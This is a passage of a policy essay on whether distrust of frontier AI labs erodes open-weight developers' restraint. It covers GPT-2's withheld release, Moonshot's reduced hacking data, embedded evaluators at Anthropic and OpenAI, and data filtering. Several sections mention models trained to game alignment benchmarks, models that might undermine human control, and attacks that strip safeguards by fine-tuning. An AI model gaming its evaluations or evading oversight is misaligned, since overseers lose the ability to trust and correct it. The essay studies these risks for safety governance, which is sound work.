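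The closest parallel in research to a lab that warns about AI while building it is a climate scientist who uses a lot of energy at home. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher who urges people to use less energy and recommends one public policy. When asked about his own home, the researcher says either that it is modest and efficient or that it is large and has a high energy bill. On a scale from −1 to +1, his credibility averaged 0.51 with the efficient home and 0.07 with the large one. They had found a similar gap in 2016, between 0.55 and 0.00.

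Support for the recommended policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for most of the six policies tested, with no detectable drop for renewable energy. Participants could therefore think the speaker was a hypocrite and still support what he proposed. But in the researchers' statistical model, 32% of those who found him least credible intended to save energy at home, compared with 92% of those who found him most credible. This is a correlation between two survey answers, and people who care about the climate may be more likely both to find him credible and to plan to save energy.

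Withholding a model that took months to build is a personal sacrifice, more like giving up flights than supporting a carbon tax. If the comparison holds, a loss of credibility would reduce voluntary restraint more than it would reduce support for AI laws. But the damage may be reversible. In a separate survey of 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues found that a scientist who had cut his own emissions was about as credible as one whose emissions had always been low.

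None of these researchers studied AI developers. No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked independent developers whether distrust of the large labs has changed what they test or release. The best available evidence is what a few developers have done and the reasons they gave.

### Connor Leahy, GPT-2 and EleutherAI

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the full version, citing the danger that people would use it to generate spam and fake news. Many commentators called this a publicity stunt. Connor Leahy, a student, tried to build a copy. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800, with free computing time from a Google programme. He said he would publish the result on 1 July, explained why in a long essay, and asked anyone who disagreed to persuade him otherwise.

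Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and two colleagues spent an hour talking to Leahy. He was grateful for their respect and learned that OpenAI had debated the decision more than he had realised, but he still meant to publish. He gave up the plan after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Leahy wrote afterwards that someone would eventually create something truly dangerous, and that developers needed accepted safety norms before then. He thought they should be able to delay a release without ridicule, even if their fears turned out to be wrong. He stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2 itself.

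Leahy therefore accepted the norm without accepting OpenAI's judgement of the hazard, at a time when many people were questioning OpenAI's sincerity. OpenAI's courtesy probably helped, but the argument that persuaded him came from a nonprofit with no model to sell. He also gave up little by holding back, and called his decision "mostly symbolic". His copy turned out to be weaker than even the reduced version OpenAI had already published, so nobody can tell from this case what he would have done with a copy that worked.

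His restraint did not keep such a model private for long. In August 2019 two master's students published their own copy. They explained in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no previous experience in language modelling, that many other people could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. They argued that secrecy was futile, which is different from accusing OpenAI of bad faith. OpenAI released the full model itself in November.

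The labs may have lost some credibility over GPT-2 even without their critics' accusations. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that anyone could by then train a model of that class for about $20. He quoted Clark's comparison with financial markets, where people can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. A developer who remembers OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 has a reason to doubt the next warning, even if they think OpenAI was sincere.

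In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group, to reproduce OpenAI's next model, GPT-3. This time they published what they built, and their largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in early 2022. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy said that such models would become cheap whatever the group did, and that he wanted academics to be able to study them "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

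EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gave three reasons for release. The first was that some important safety research requires direct access to a large model. The second was that, in the group's estimate, more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published a paper showing how simple the method was. The third was that withholding models would not protect society from disinformation, which people could already spread by cheaper means. The group wrote that the alarm over disinformation had "many of the hallmarks of security theatre", because a large company gives up almost nothing by selling access to its model and claiming credit for safety.

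That last remark comes close to the accusation of capture, since it treats the labs' caution as easy and convenient. But the argument for releasing the model would still hold without it, because the other two reasons concern the value of research and the futility of secrecy. EleutherAI no longer deferred to OpenAI about which models to withhold, but it said it would still not release a "truly unprecedentedly large" model, because nobody could know what it might do.

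Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, later told the US Senate that its founders thought OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had stifled research, especially on the model's limitations and biases. If so, they were reacting more to OpenAI's secrecy than to any theory about its motives. Other labs that restrict a model in the name of safety should expect some safety researchers to respond by building their own.

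### Moonshot removes hacking data

The distillation accusation and the sanctions threat of July 2026 gave Moonshot more reason than most companies to ignore the American labs. Three months later it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking before publishing the weights.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, so it removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general programming tasks. Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to gain the ability to run arbitrary code. A version trained with the security-related material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released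 version succeeded on 81.0%.

The reduction is real but modest. Maier notes that the model anyone can now download is still substantially better at hacking than K3, which Moonshot offered in July. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

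Under that rule, how far Moonshot will go depends on what OpenAI and Anthropic have already released, whether or not Moonshot's developers admire them. If these closed labs sold stronger hacking models sooner, Moonshot could publish stronger ones sooner too.

Fear of the law is another possible explanation. A week before the announcement, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware and restrictions on exporting AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot removed the data during training, so it must have started before the draft appeared, but it may have known what officials were planning. It also had to worry about American sanctions. The case is good evidence that a developer can hold something back while on bad terms with the labs that ask for restraint, but much weaker evidence that Moonshot did so out of conscience.

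### The double standard over distillation

The charge of hypocrisy has hurt Anthropic most visibly over its complaint about distillation. Anthropic accused Chinese labs of training their models on Claude's answers, and Forkast puts the number of fraudulent accounts involved at about 24,000. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, later made a similar accusation against Moonshot over Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's poor results on software exploits somewhat support his claim, though a model can be weak at hacking for many other reasons.

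Critics reply that Anthropic built Claude partly from other people's work. Authors sued the company for copying their books. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then settled the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote that objecting to the copying of outputs after copying inputs without permission "requires more explanation than it has received".

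Anthropic can answer in part that the ruling does not make its training method illegitimate, because the judge objected to how it had obtained the books and accepted its use of them for training. But the same reasoning could help Moonshot, which might say that learning from Claude's answers is also fair and that only the fake accounts were wrong. Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is the strongest legal claim against distillation in most cases. The dispute would then be mainly about terms of service, which do not bind anyone who never agreed to them.

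The best distinction between distilling Claude and copying a novel concerns safety. A company that distils Claude may acquire its abilities without its safeguards, while copying a novel gives nobody a dangerous ability. This is a reason to worry about a distilled model that can help someone make a weapon, but not about one that has only become good at designing websites, although Anthropic loses customers to both.

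A developer who finds the complaint hypocritical has a reason to ignore Anthropic's views on distillation, but not to publish a model that can help design a pathogen. However, Amodei's July statement recommended both action against distillation and mandatory safety testing, and a reader who decides that the first proposal protects Anthropic's revenue may well assume the same about the second. If Jordan and her colleagues are right, Anthropic would lose less by openly admitting that it once took material it had no right to, which is different from paying to settle a lawsuit.

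### Why small losses of restraint could matter

Suppose 20 developers can each build a dangerous model, and each decides independently whether to publish it. If each has a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one publishes is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). If each developer's chance of holding back falls to 95%, the chance of at least one release rises to about 64%.

The fall also weakens each developer's own reason to hold back. At 99%, a developer who is tempted to publish can expect a 17% chance that at least one of the other 19 will publish anyway. At 95% that chance is 62%, and the developer could reasonably ask what holding back would achieve. EleutherAI and the two master's students both argued along these lines. Even developers who never believed the accusation could then stop holding back, if they thought that others believed it.

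The example assumes that the 20 developers decide independently, but real developers read the same arguments and watch one another. If all 20 always made the same choice, a 95% chance for each would also be a 95% chance for the group. The true figure is probably between 95% and the 36% that results from independent decisions.

Developers also differ in how cautious they are. If 19 were certain to hold back and one was certain to publish, the average chance of holding back would still be 95%, but the chance that nobody published would be zero. Persuading the 19 to be more cautious would achieve nothing in that case, and an accusation that influenced only them would do little harm as long as they still held back. The accusation matters if it changes the mind of someone close to publishing.

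The number of developers also matters. With only five, a fall in each one's chance of restraint from 99% to 95% lowers the chance that all hold back from 95% to 77%, a serious but much smaller drop. Few organisations can build a model near the frontier at first, but more can as the cost falls. Each developer also faces the decision repeatedly. If 20 developers, each with a 99% chance of restraint, faced it for ten successive models, the chance that none ever published would be about 13%.

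A single release is also not always enough to do the damage. AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models with hacking skills. But K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which is too much for an ordinary computer, though a criminal could rent a larger one. Restraint by most developers can also help even if it only delays the first release, because it gives defenders more time.

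Nobody has measured how much the accusation lowers each developer's willingness to hold back, which is the most important number. The drop could be four percentage points or zero. A change of that size would not show up in the public record, because if 20 developers each had a 95% chance of holding back, there would still be no release about a third of the time.

### Would they have published anyway?

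A sceptic can say that the accusation changes nothing, because developers publish for profit and use the accusation afterwards as an excuse. Moonshot had practical reasons to give its model away. Scientific American reported that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after announcing K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. The licence for Moonshot's earlier K2 model also made its largest users advertise it. Willison quotes a clause requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

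The order of events fits this explanation. Meta was already releasing Llama models when LeCun accused the closed labs of lobbying for regulatory capture in October 2023, and Moonshot released K2 three months before Sacks accused Anthropic, so neither company needed the accusation to start. Profit explains EleutherAI much less well, since it was a group of volunteers using donated computing power. But its founders wanted to do research and had reasons for publishing that did not depend on the labs' motives.

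The accusation could make a release easier even if it is only an excuse and never gave anyone the idea. A company that wants to publish may have engineers who object, customers who worry and officials who ask questions, and "we are breaking up a cartel" is a better answer to them than "we need the publicity". This effect would be hard to detect from outside, because the company would have had a commercial motive all along.

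Commercial pressure also limits what the labs' moral authority could achieve at its best. Leahy was open to persuasion partly because he had little money at stake. People in his position, such as students, volunteers and academics, are probably the most affected by their opinion of Anthropic, but few of them can afford to train a frontier model. They can modify a published model and remove its safeguards for far less. The companies that can train a frontier model have investors to satisfy, and Moonshot's record suggests that they will give more weight to governments and competitors than to Amodei's reputation.

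## What would make safety norms credible to independent developers

A developer can hold back a dangerous model without trusting Anthropic. Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private after a researcher at a nonprofit persuaded him, though he never accepted OpenAI's view of the danger. Several proposed remedies could work similarly, by changing who writes the norm, who checks the evidence or who controls the safeguards. None addresses all four claims behind the charge of capture: that the warnings are false, that they are insincere, that the rules favour incumbents, and that the companies have no right to set the rules.

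### Rules written by the people they bind

Konwinski complained that Anthropic had assumed a decision was its to make. Letting independent developers help write safety norms would address that complaint directly, and there is some evidence that people follow rules better when they had a say in them.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared ways that fishermen, herders and farmers had managed resources that any of them could ruin by taking too much. Some of these arrangements had lasted for generations, and others had failed. In the lasting ones, most of the people bound by the rules could take part in changing them. One of her cases was the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The limit suited local conditions, and a neighbour could check it by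 counting cows.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found that the evidence largely supported Ostrom's principles. But communities whose members already get on well may be more likely to write rules together, so these studies cannot easily show that participation causes compliance. *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, addresses this problem with a laboratory experiment. Participants played a game in which each could gain by cheating a partner, then voted on whether to penalise cheating. A computer either followed the vote or made the choice itself. The same penalty led to more cooperation when the participants' vote had decided it than when the computer had.

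Törbel's herders knew one another, and their own cows went hungry if the pasture failed. By contrast, anyone in the world can publish an AI model, and most of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on people who had no part in releasing it. A committee of open-weight developers could therefore sincerely agree on a norm that was much too weak. It would need members, such as hospital security staff and public health officials, who speak for the likely victims. It would also need to limit the influence of companies like Nvidia and Meta, which support open weights but are hardly independent in the way EleutherAI is.

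Some open bodies already set standards in related areas. The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, released a tool in 2025 for signing models, which lets users check whether anyone has altered the files. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, publishes a benchmark that grades models' responses to prompts about twelve kinds of hazard. Neither project covers when a developer should withhold a model's weights. The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI comes closer to a credible norm, because it sets triggers for that decision and Z.AI is an open-weight company. Small developers would find it more credible if some of them had been co-authors too.

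### The same standard for open and closed models

A common standard would answer the claim that the rules favour incumbents if it limited the harm a model could do without prescribing how developers must prevent it. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, and 100 would succeed if nothing stopped them. A closed developer's filters stop 95 of those 100, so five succeed. If anyone can remove the safeguards from an open version, all 100 succeed. A standard that allowed up to ten successes would pass the closed model and fail the open one. But it would also pass an open model that had never learned enough to help more than eight of the 1,000, and fail a closed model whose filters stopped only 80 of the 100.

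Anthropic's July proposal to test open and closed models alike, and to exempt the less capable ones, comes close to a credible norm. The American and British government institutes already run the same hacking tests on both kinds of model. But no limit has been agreed on, and independent developers have little reason to accept one that Anthropic proposes without them.

The timing of the tests also affects fairness. If testing happens only before public release, an open-weight developer bears the full burden, while a large lab can use an untested model internally for months. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Amodei's November outline for a law would require a risk assessment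 whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it would let the government block internal use as well as release. Lifland supports both ideas in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. These duties would fall mostly on the large labs, so they would make the system look less like a barrier against newcomers.

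Publishing the evidence behind safety warnings would help answer the claim that the warnings are false. Independent developers would need to see how many tests the assessors ran, how hard they tried to draw out a dangerous ability, and how the model scored. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as evaluators' access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A duty to publish repeatable evidence would be harder for large labs to meet than for developers of open-weight models, because anyone with the hardware can repeat a published test on an open-weight model, while nobody outside the company can repeat one on a closed model that the public has never used.

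The best objection to a common standard is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to tell whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She worries that people talk about "auditing" and "verifying" safety before the science can support it, and she wants the underlying evidence made public so that people can work out standards. Until they do, a test could be bad even if it applied equally to every developer. For now, a common standard is more practical for hacking, where a tester can see whether an attack worked, than for loss of control.

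### Evaluators inside the labs

Evaluators embedded in an AI company see internal results that the company could otherwise select or exaggerate, so they could help answer the claims that its warnings are false or insincere, but they would not resolve the dispute over who has the right to set the rules.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

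OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how models behave. In September Sam Altman, too, had promised "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower terms.

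| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and workspace | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with approved employees | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, with their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests |
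| Company's power over the report | No veto, but can require redactions | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redaction of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How the conditions and redactions affected its conclusions | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions |

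Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive an unredacted copy of Transluce's findings, including what the public cannot see.

The arrangement would give little protection to a worried employee who wanted to speak privately. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale,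 complained to NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Under the other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. He judged that the programme fell short of Altman's promise but was glad that OpenAI had started it voluntarily.

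METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives the first results from METR's new access. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR probably would not have reported this if it existed only to reassure the public.

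A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers could see this as an effort to keep AI from advancing too fast or as a way to protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Independent developers are among those "other AI developers", so Anthropic withheld evidence from some of the people it hopes to persuade. They have to trust METR's account of what that evidence showed, though METR does not sell AI models itself.

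Redaction was less of a problem earlier in the year. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cases noted in the report. The autumn assessment concerned how fast Anthropic was using AI to improve AI, and that information is much more valuable to a competitor. Deeper access may therefore let evaluators reach better conclusions but leave them less able to show their reasons.

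Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give companies this time to keep criminals from exploiting a flaw before it is fixed. The delay makes less sense when assessors find that a company has broken a promise, because no fix would make that finding safer to publish.

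#### Pay, friendships and the power to say no

Dave Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators, and how much. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator who sits at the next desk, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply to work at Anthropic. If Anthropic's investors fund matching salaries for evaluators, he argues, the evaluators will not be independent.

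Evaluators and AI companies have tried several ways to limit conflicts of interest. METR's policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot beyond the cost of computing. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These measures do more to prevent bribery than to remove career incentives, because an unpaid evaluator may still hope for a job at an AI company.

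Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, the consulting company, is harder to defend. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither existed yet. Anthropic deserves credit for its candour, but an independent developer would still have good reason to discount a favourable report from Accenture, which is both a supplier to Anthropic and a major customer.

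SE Gyges, an AI blogger, doubts that even METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

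METR's willingness to dispute the early-warning threshold is some evidence against the charge of dependence, but it does not show that METR has authority over Anthropic. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could only tell the public. The embarrassment would be a real penalty for a company that sells itself as careful, but METR could not impose a fine.

Open-weight developers may care most about the evaluators' social ties, because they tend to see METR, Apollo and Anthropic's safety staff as members of one movement. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation. A Hugging Face team would be much harder to dismiss, because the company hosts the open-model community, signed the July letter and was itself a victim of OpenAI's models. If that team confirmed one of Anthropic's warnings, the confirmation would come from a company whose business would suffer if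 governments restricted open weights.

### The training delay as a costly signal

A lab can answer the claim that its warnings are insincere by doing something that costs more than a reputation for sincerity is worth. Suppose that reputation is worth $1 billion to a lab, through easier hiring and friendlier treatment by governments. A lab that cares only about money would spend up to $1 billion on an act that earned it, while a lab that also values safety might spend $2 billion. Outsiders can't distinguish the two labs by an act that costs $300 million, since both would do it, but they can by one that costs $1.5 billion, since only the lab that values safety would.

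In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He explained that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop future ones.

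The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate how much difference these steps would make. Lifland reports that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can apply any new improvements when training starts. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the automation of research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

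The estimate of two to three days measures the delay's benefit to the world, but a signal's credibility depends on its cost to the sender, so critics who cite the estimate to call the delay a gesture are using the wrong measure. A company could lose a great deal of money on a delay that made nobody safer. Anthropic's cost is uncertain. At the $65 billion annual rate it had reached in August, six weeks of revenue comes to $7.5 billion, but the company went on selling its existing models. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay would postpone about $750 million of sales, an amount that an insincere lab would have paid in the example above. The delay might also lose Anthropic some customers to a competitor that moved first.

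Investors do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt Anthropic much. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that shares in the company, by then publicly traded, rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have liked the proposed law more than the delay, but an announcement that raises a company's value is not much of a sacrifice, whatever its motive.

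Amodei's own theory of how Anthropic influences the industry makes responsible conduct an even weaker signal of sincerity. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, responsible conduct helps a company compete. That is very good for safety, but it means an insincere company would also have a reason to behave responsibly.

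An insincere company might have announced a delay that it needed anyway, perhaps because it was short of computing power or its security work was late. It would have chosen a short delay for itself while asking Congress to impose a longer one on everybody, and it would have continued its research. Anthropic's record fits much of this, since it chose 14 days and not 60. But a cynical company could have published the essay without any delay and got most of the same publicity. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also pointed to other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety work. If a sincere company were twice as likely as an insincere one to do all this, a reader who began with a 50% belief in Anthropic's sincerity should move to about 67%.

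METR could make Anthropic's delay in training a much stronger signal by confirming that the company had been ready to start in November and had no commercial reason to wait. Independent developers might be more impressed if Anthropic gave up something that critics accuse it of using safety norms to protect. For example, it could promise in its terms of service never to use safety as a reason to restrict a customer for competing with it.

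### Safeguards that open developers can use themselves

Safeguards built into a model's weights would help answer the claim that safety rules favour incumbents, because small open-weight developers could meet the same standard as large companies and still release their models openly.

Developers usually safeguard a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, and someone who downloads the model can recover it with a little further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute.

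The researchers ran a quick search of the training text for terms associated with biological threats, then used a small language model to choose which of the flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full collection, and compared them on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The models trained on filtered text did far worse on those questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

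The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had rarely survived more than a few dozen such steps. The filtered models substantially resisted the whole attack, and the researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over the earlier methods.

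Filtered models could still use the missing dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder for an amateur who relies on the model's own knowledge, but does much less to stop someone who can already find the right papers.

Filtering may also work less well in large models. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations for each parameter and token), training one of the study's models on about 550 billion tokens took roughly 2 × 10^22 operations. A model at the 10^26 threshold takes over 4,000 times as much, and a more capable model may be able to use the ordinary biology left in its training data to work out what the filter removed. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss-120b, but the model still came close to the company's frontier closed model on practical biology. OpenAI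 used a different filter, so this does not refute the study, but it is a reason not to assume that every filter will work.

Filtering suits hacking less well than biology. A model can be useful to nearly everyone without knowing how to enhance a virus, but finding software flaws takes many of the same skills as writing good software. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro produced only a modest reduction.

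Modular training is an alternative to discarding the dangerous text. The developer trains the model on it but confines most of what the model learns from it to a designated part of the network. The developer can delete that part before publishing the weights, and could keep the full version for vetted users such as vaccine researchers. Anthropic has studied such strategies with AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment.

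Igor Shilov and colleagues tested a related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to weights that they then removed. Restoring the knowledge took an attacker seven times as many steps of further training as it did with a standard method that tries to erase knowledge after training. Their method also handled mislabelled documents better than filtering did, because related knowledge tended to end up in the removable weights. The models were small, and nobody can yet be sure that dangerous and harmless knowledge will separate as cleanly in a frontier model.

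Both methods have to be applied during the main training, so someone who adapts a finished model can't use them and depends on a larger developer having filtered the original. But anyone who trains a model from scratch can use them without asking permission. EleutherAI's part in the first study also matters for this reason, because a group that published its own models in objection to OpenAI's secrecy has shown open developers how to leave dangerous knowledge out.

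### Free tests, shared computing and protection for researchers

CAISI and AISI could go further towards meeting Eric Miller's objection about cost if they tested small developers' models free of charge before release and sent each developer a confidential report. But a public institute with limited staff would probably give priority to the most capable models, so a volunteer project might wait for months. A fixed deadline, after which the developer could publish without the test, would protect small developers of the least capable models from long delays, but it would be dangerous for a model near the frontier.

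Independent developers are also short of computing power. Since January 2024 the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time and other help donated by government agencies and companies. Such a scheme lets a university group repeat a lab's experiment or train its own filtered model, which helps outsiders check whether a warning is true. The donors include some of the companies whose claims need checking. Researchers can also use computing time to make models more capable, so a safety programme that hands it out would need some rule about what people may build.

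Independent researchers who want to test closed models also face a legal risk. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explained that company terms often forbid the tests that reveal misuse, so a researcher may lose an account or face a lawsuit. They asked companies to promise not to sue people or close their accounts for doing research in good faith and reporting flaws responsibly. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

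This protection would help answer the claim that the warnings are false, in one respect better than embedded evaluators can, because a sceptic from the open-weight camp could run the test personally. The best objection is that a criminal could pose as a researcher, but the promises would cover only people who follow disclosure rules, and a company could still block an answer that would help someone make a weapon. Protected researchers would also see far less than METR does, because they could test public models but couldn't find out how Anthropic's unreleased models have recently behaved.

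### Who would pay, and where the remedies conflict

The evaluated companies can easily afford all this. Anthropic's expected spending with Accenture, at least $200 million a year, is about 0.3% of its revenue at the August rate. The difficulty is that companies pay the evaluators who report on them. A common fund could pay the evaluators instead, financed by a levy on AI developers like the fees that tobacco companies pay the FDA. At 0.1% of revenue, Anthropic would contribute $65 million a year and a company earning $500 million would contribute $500,000. If an evaluation costs $1 million, Anthropic's share would cover 65 evaluations, including free tests for developers who are exempt from the levy.

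A compulsory levy needs a law, and whoever controlled the fund would decide which evaluators get work. Government money has the same problem, and it is worse while the administration is in a running dispute with Anthropic. Donors could pay instead, but Joe Lonsdale's complaint about "an oligopoly" was aimed mainly at donors close to the two leading labs. A board with some seats held by independent developers would be the most credible option to them, and it would also give them a share in writing the norms.

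Some of the remedies conflict. Independent developers need published evidence before they will believe a warning, but publishing how Anthropic speeds up its research could speed up everyone else's. Evaluators could reduce this conflict by publishing their test methods and the direction of each result while withholding details that a competitor could copy, but developers would then have to trust them about what they withheld.

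Developers are more willing to comply with a safety norm they helped write, but they may write one that requires little of them. Safety advocates would then have a rule that developers consider legitimate but that does not prevent the harm. The government could set the limit on harm and let developers decide how to meet it. This would resemble many of Ostrom's cases, in which local people made their own rules within limits that a higher authority recognised.

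Protecting researchers conflicts with stopping distillation. A team that sends Claude a million questions to study its flaws looks much like a company copying it, so a lab that blocks one will often block the other. Anthropic could separate them more fairly by looking at whether they use the answers to test safety or to train a competing model, but it usually cannot see that until later.

Filtering also has a drawback for defenders. GLM-5.2 would have been less useful to Hugging Face after the July break-in if its developer had filtered out security knowledge. Developers can avoid most of this problem by filtering biology much more aggressively than hacking, because a company under attack needs to understand malicious software but not how to make a biological virus spread.
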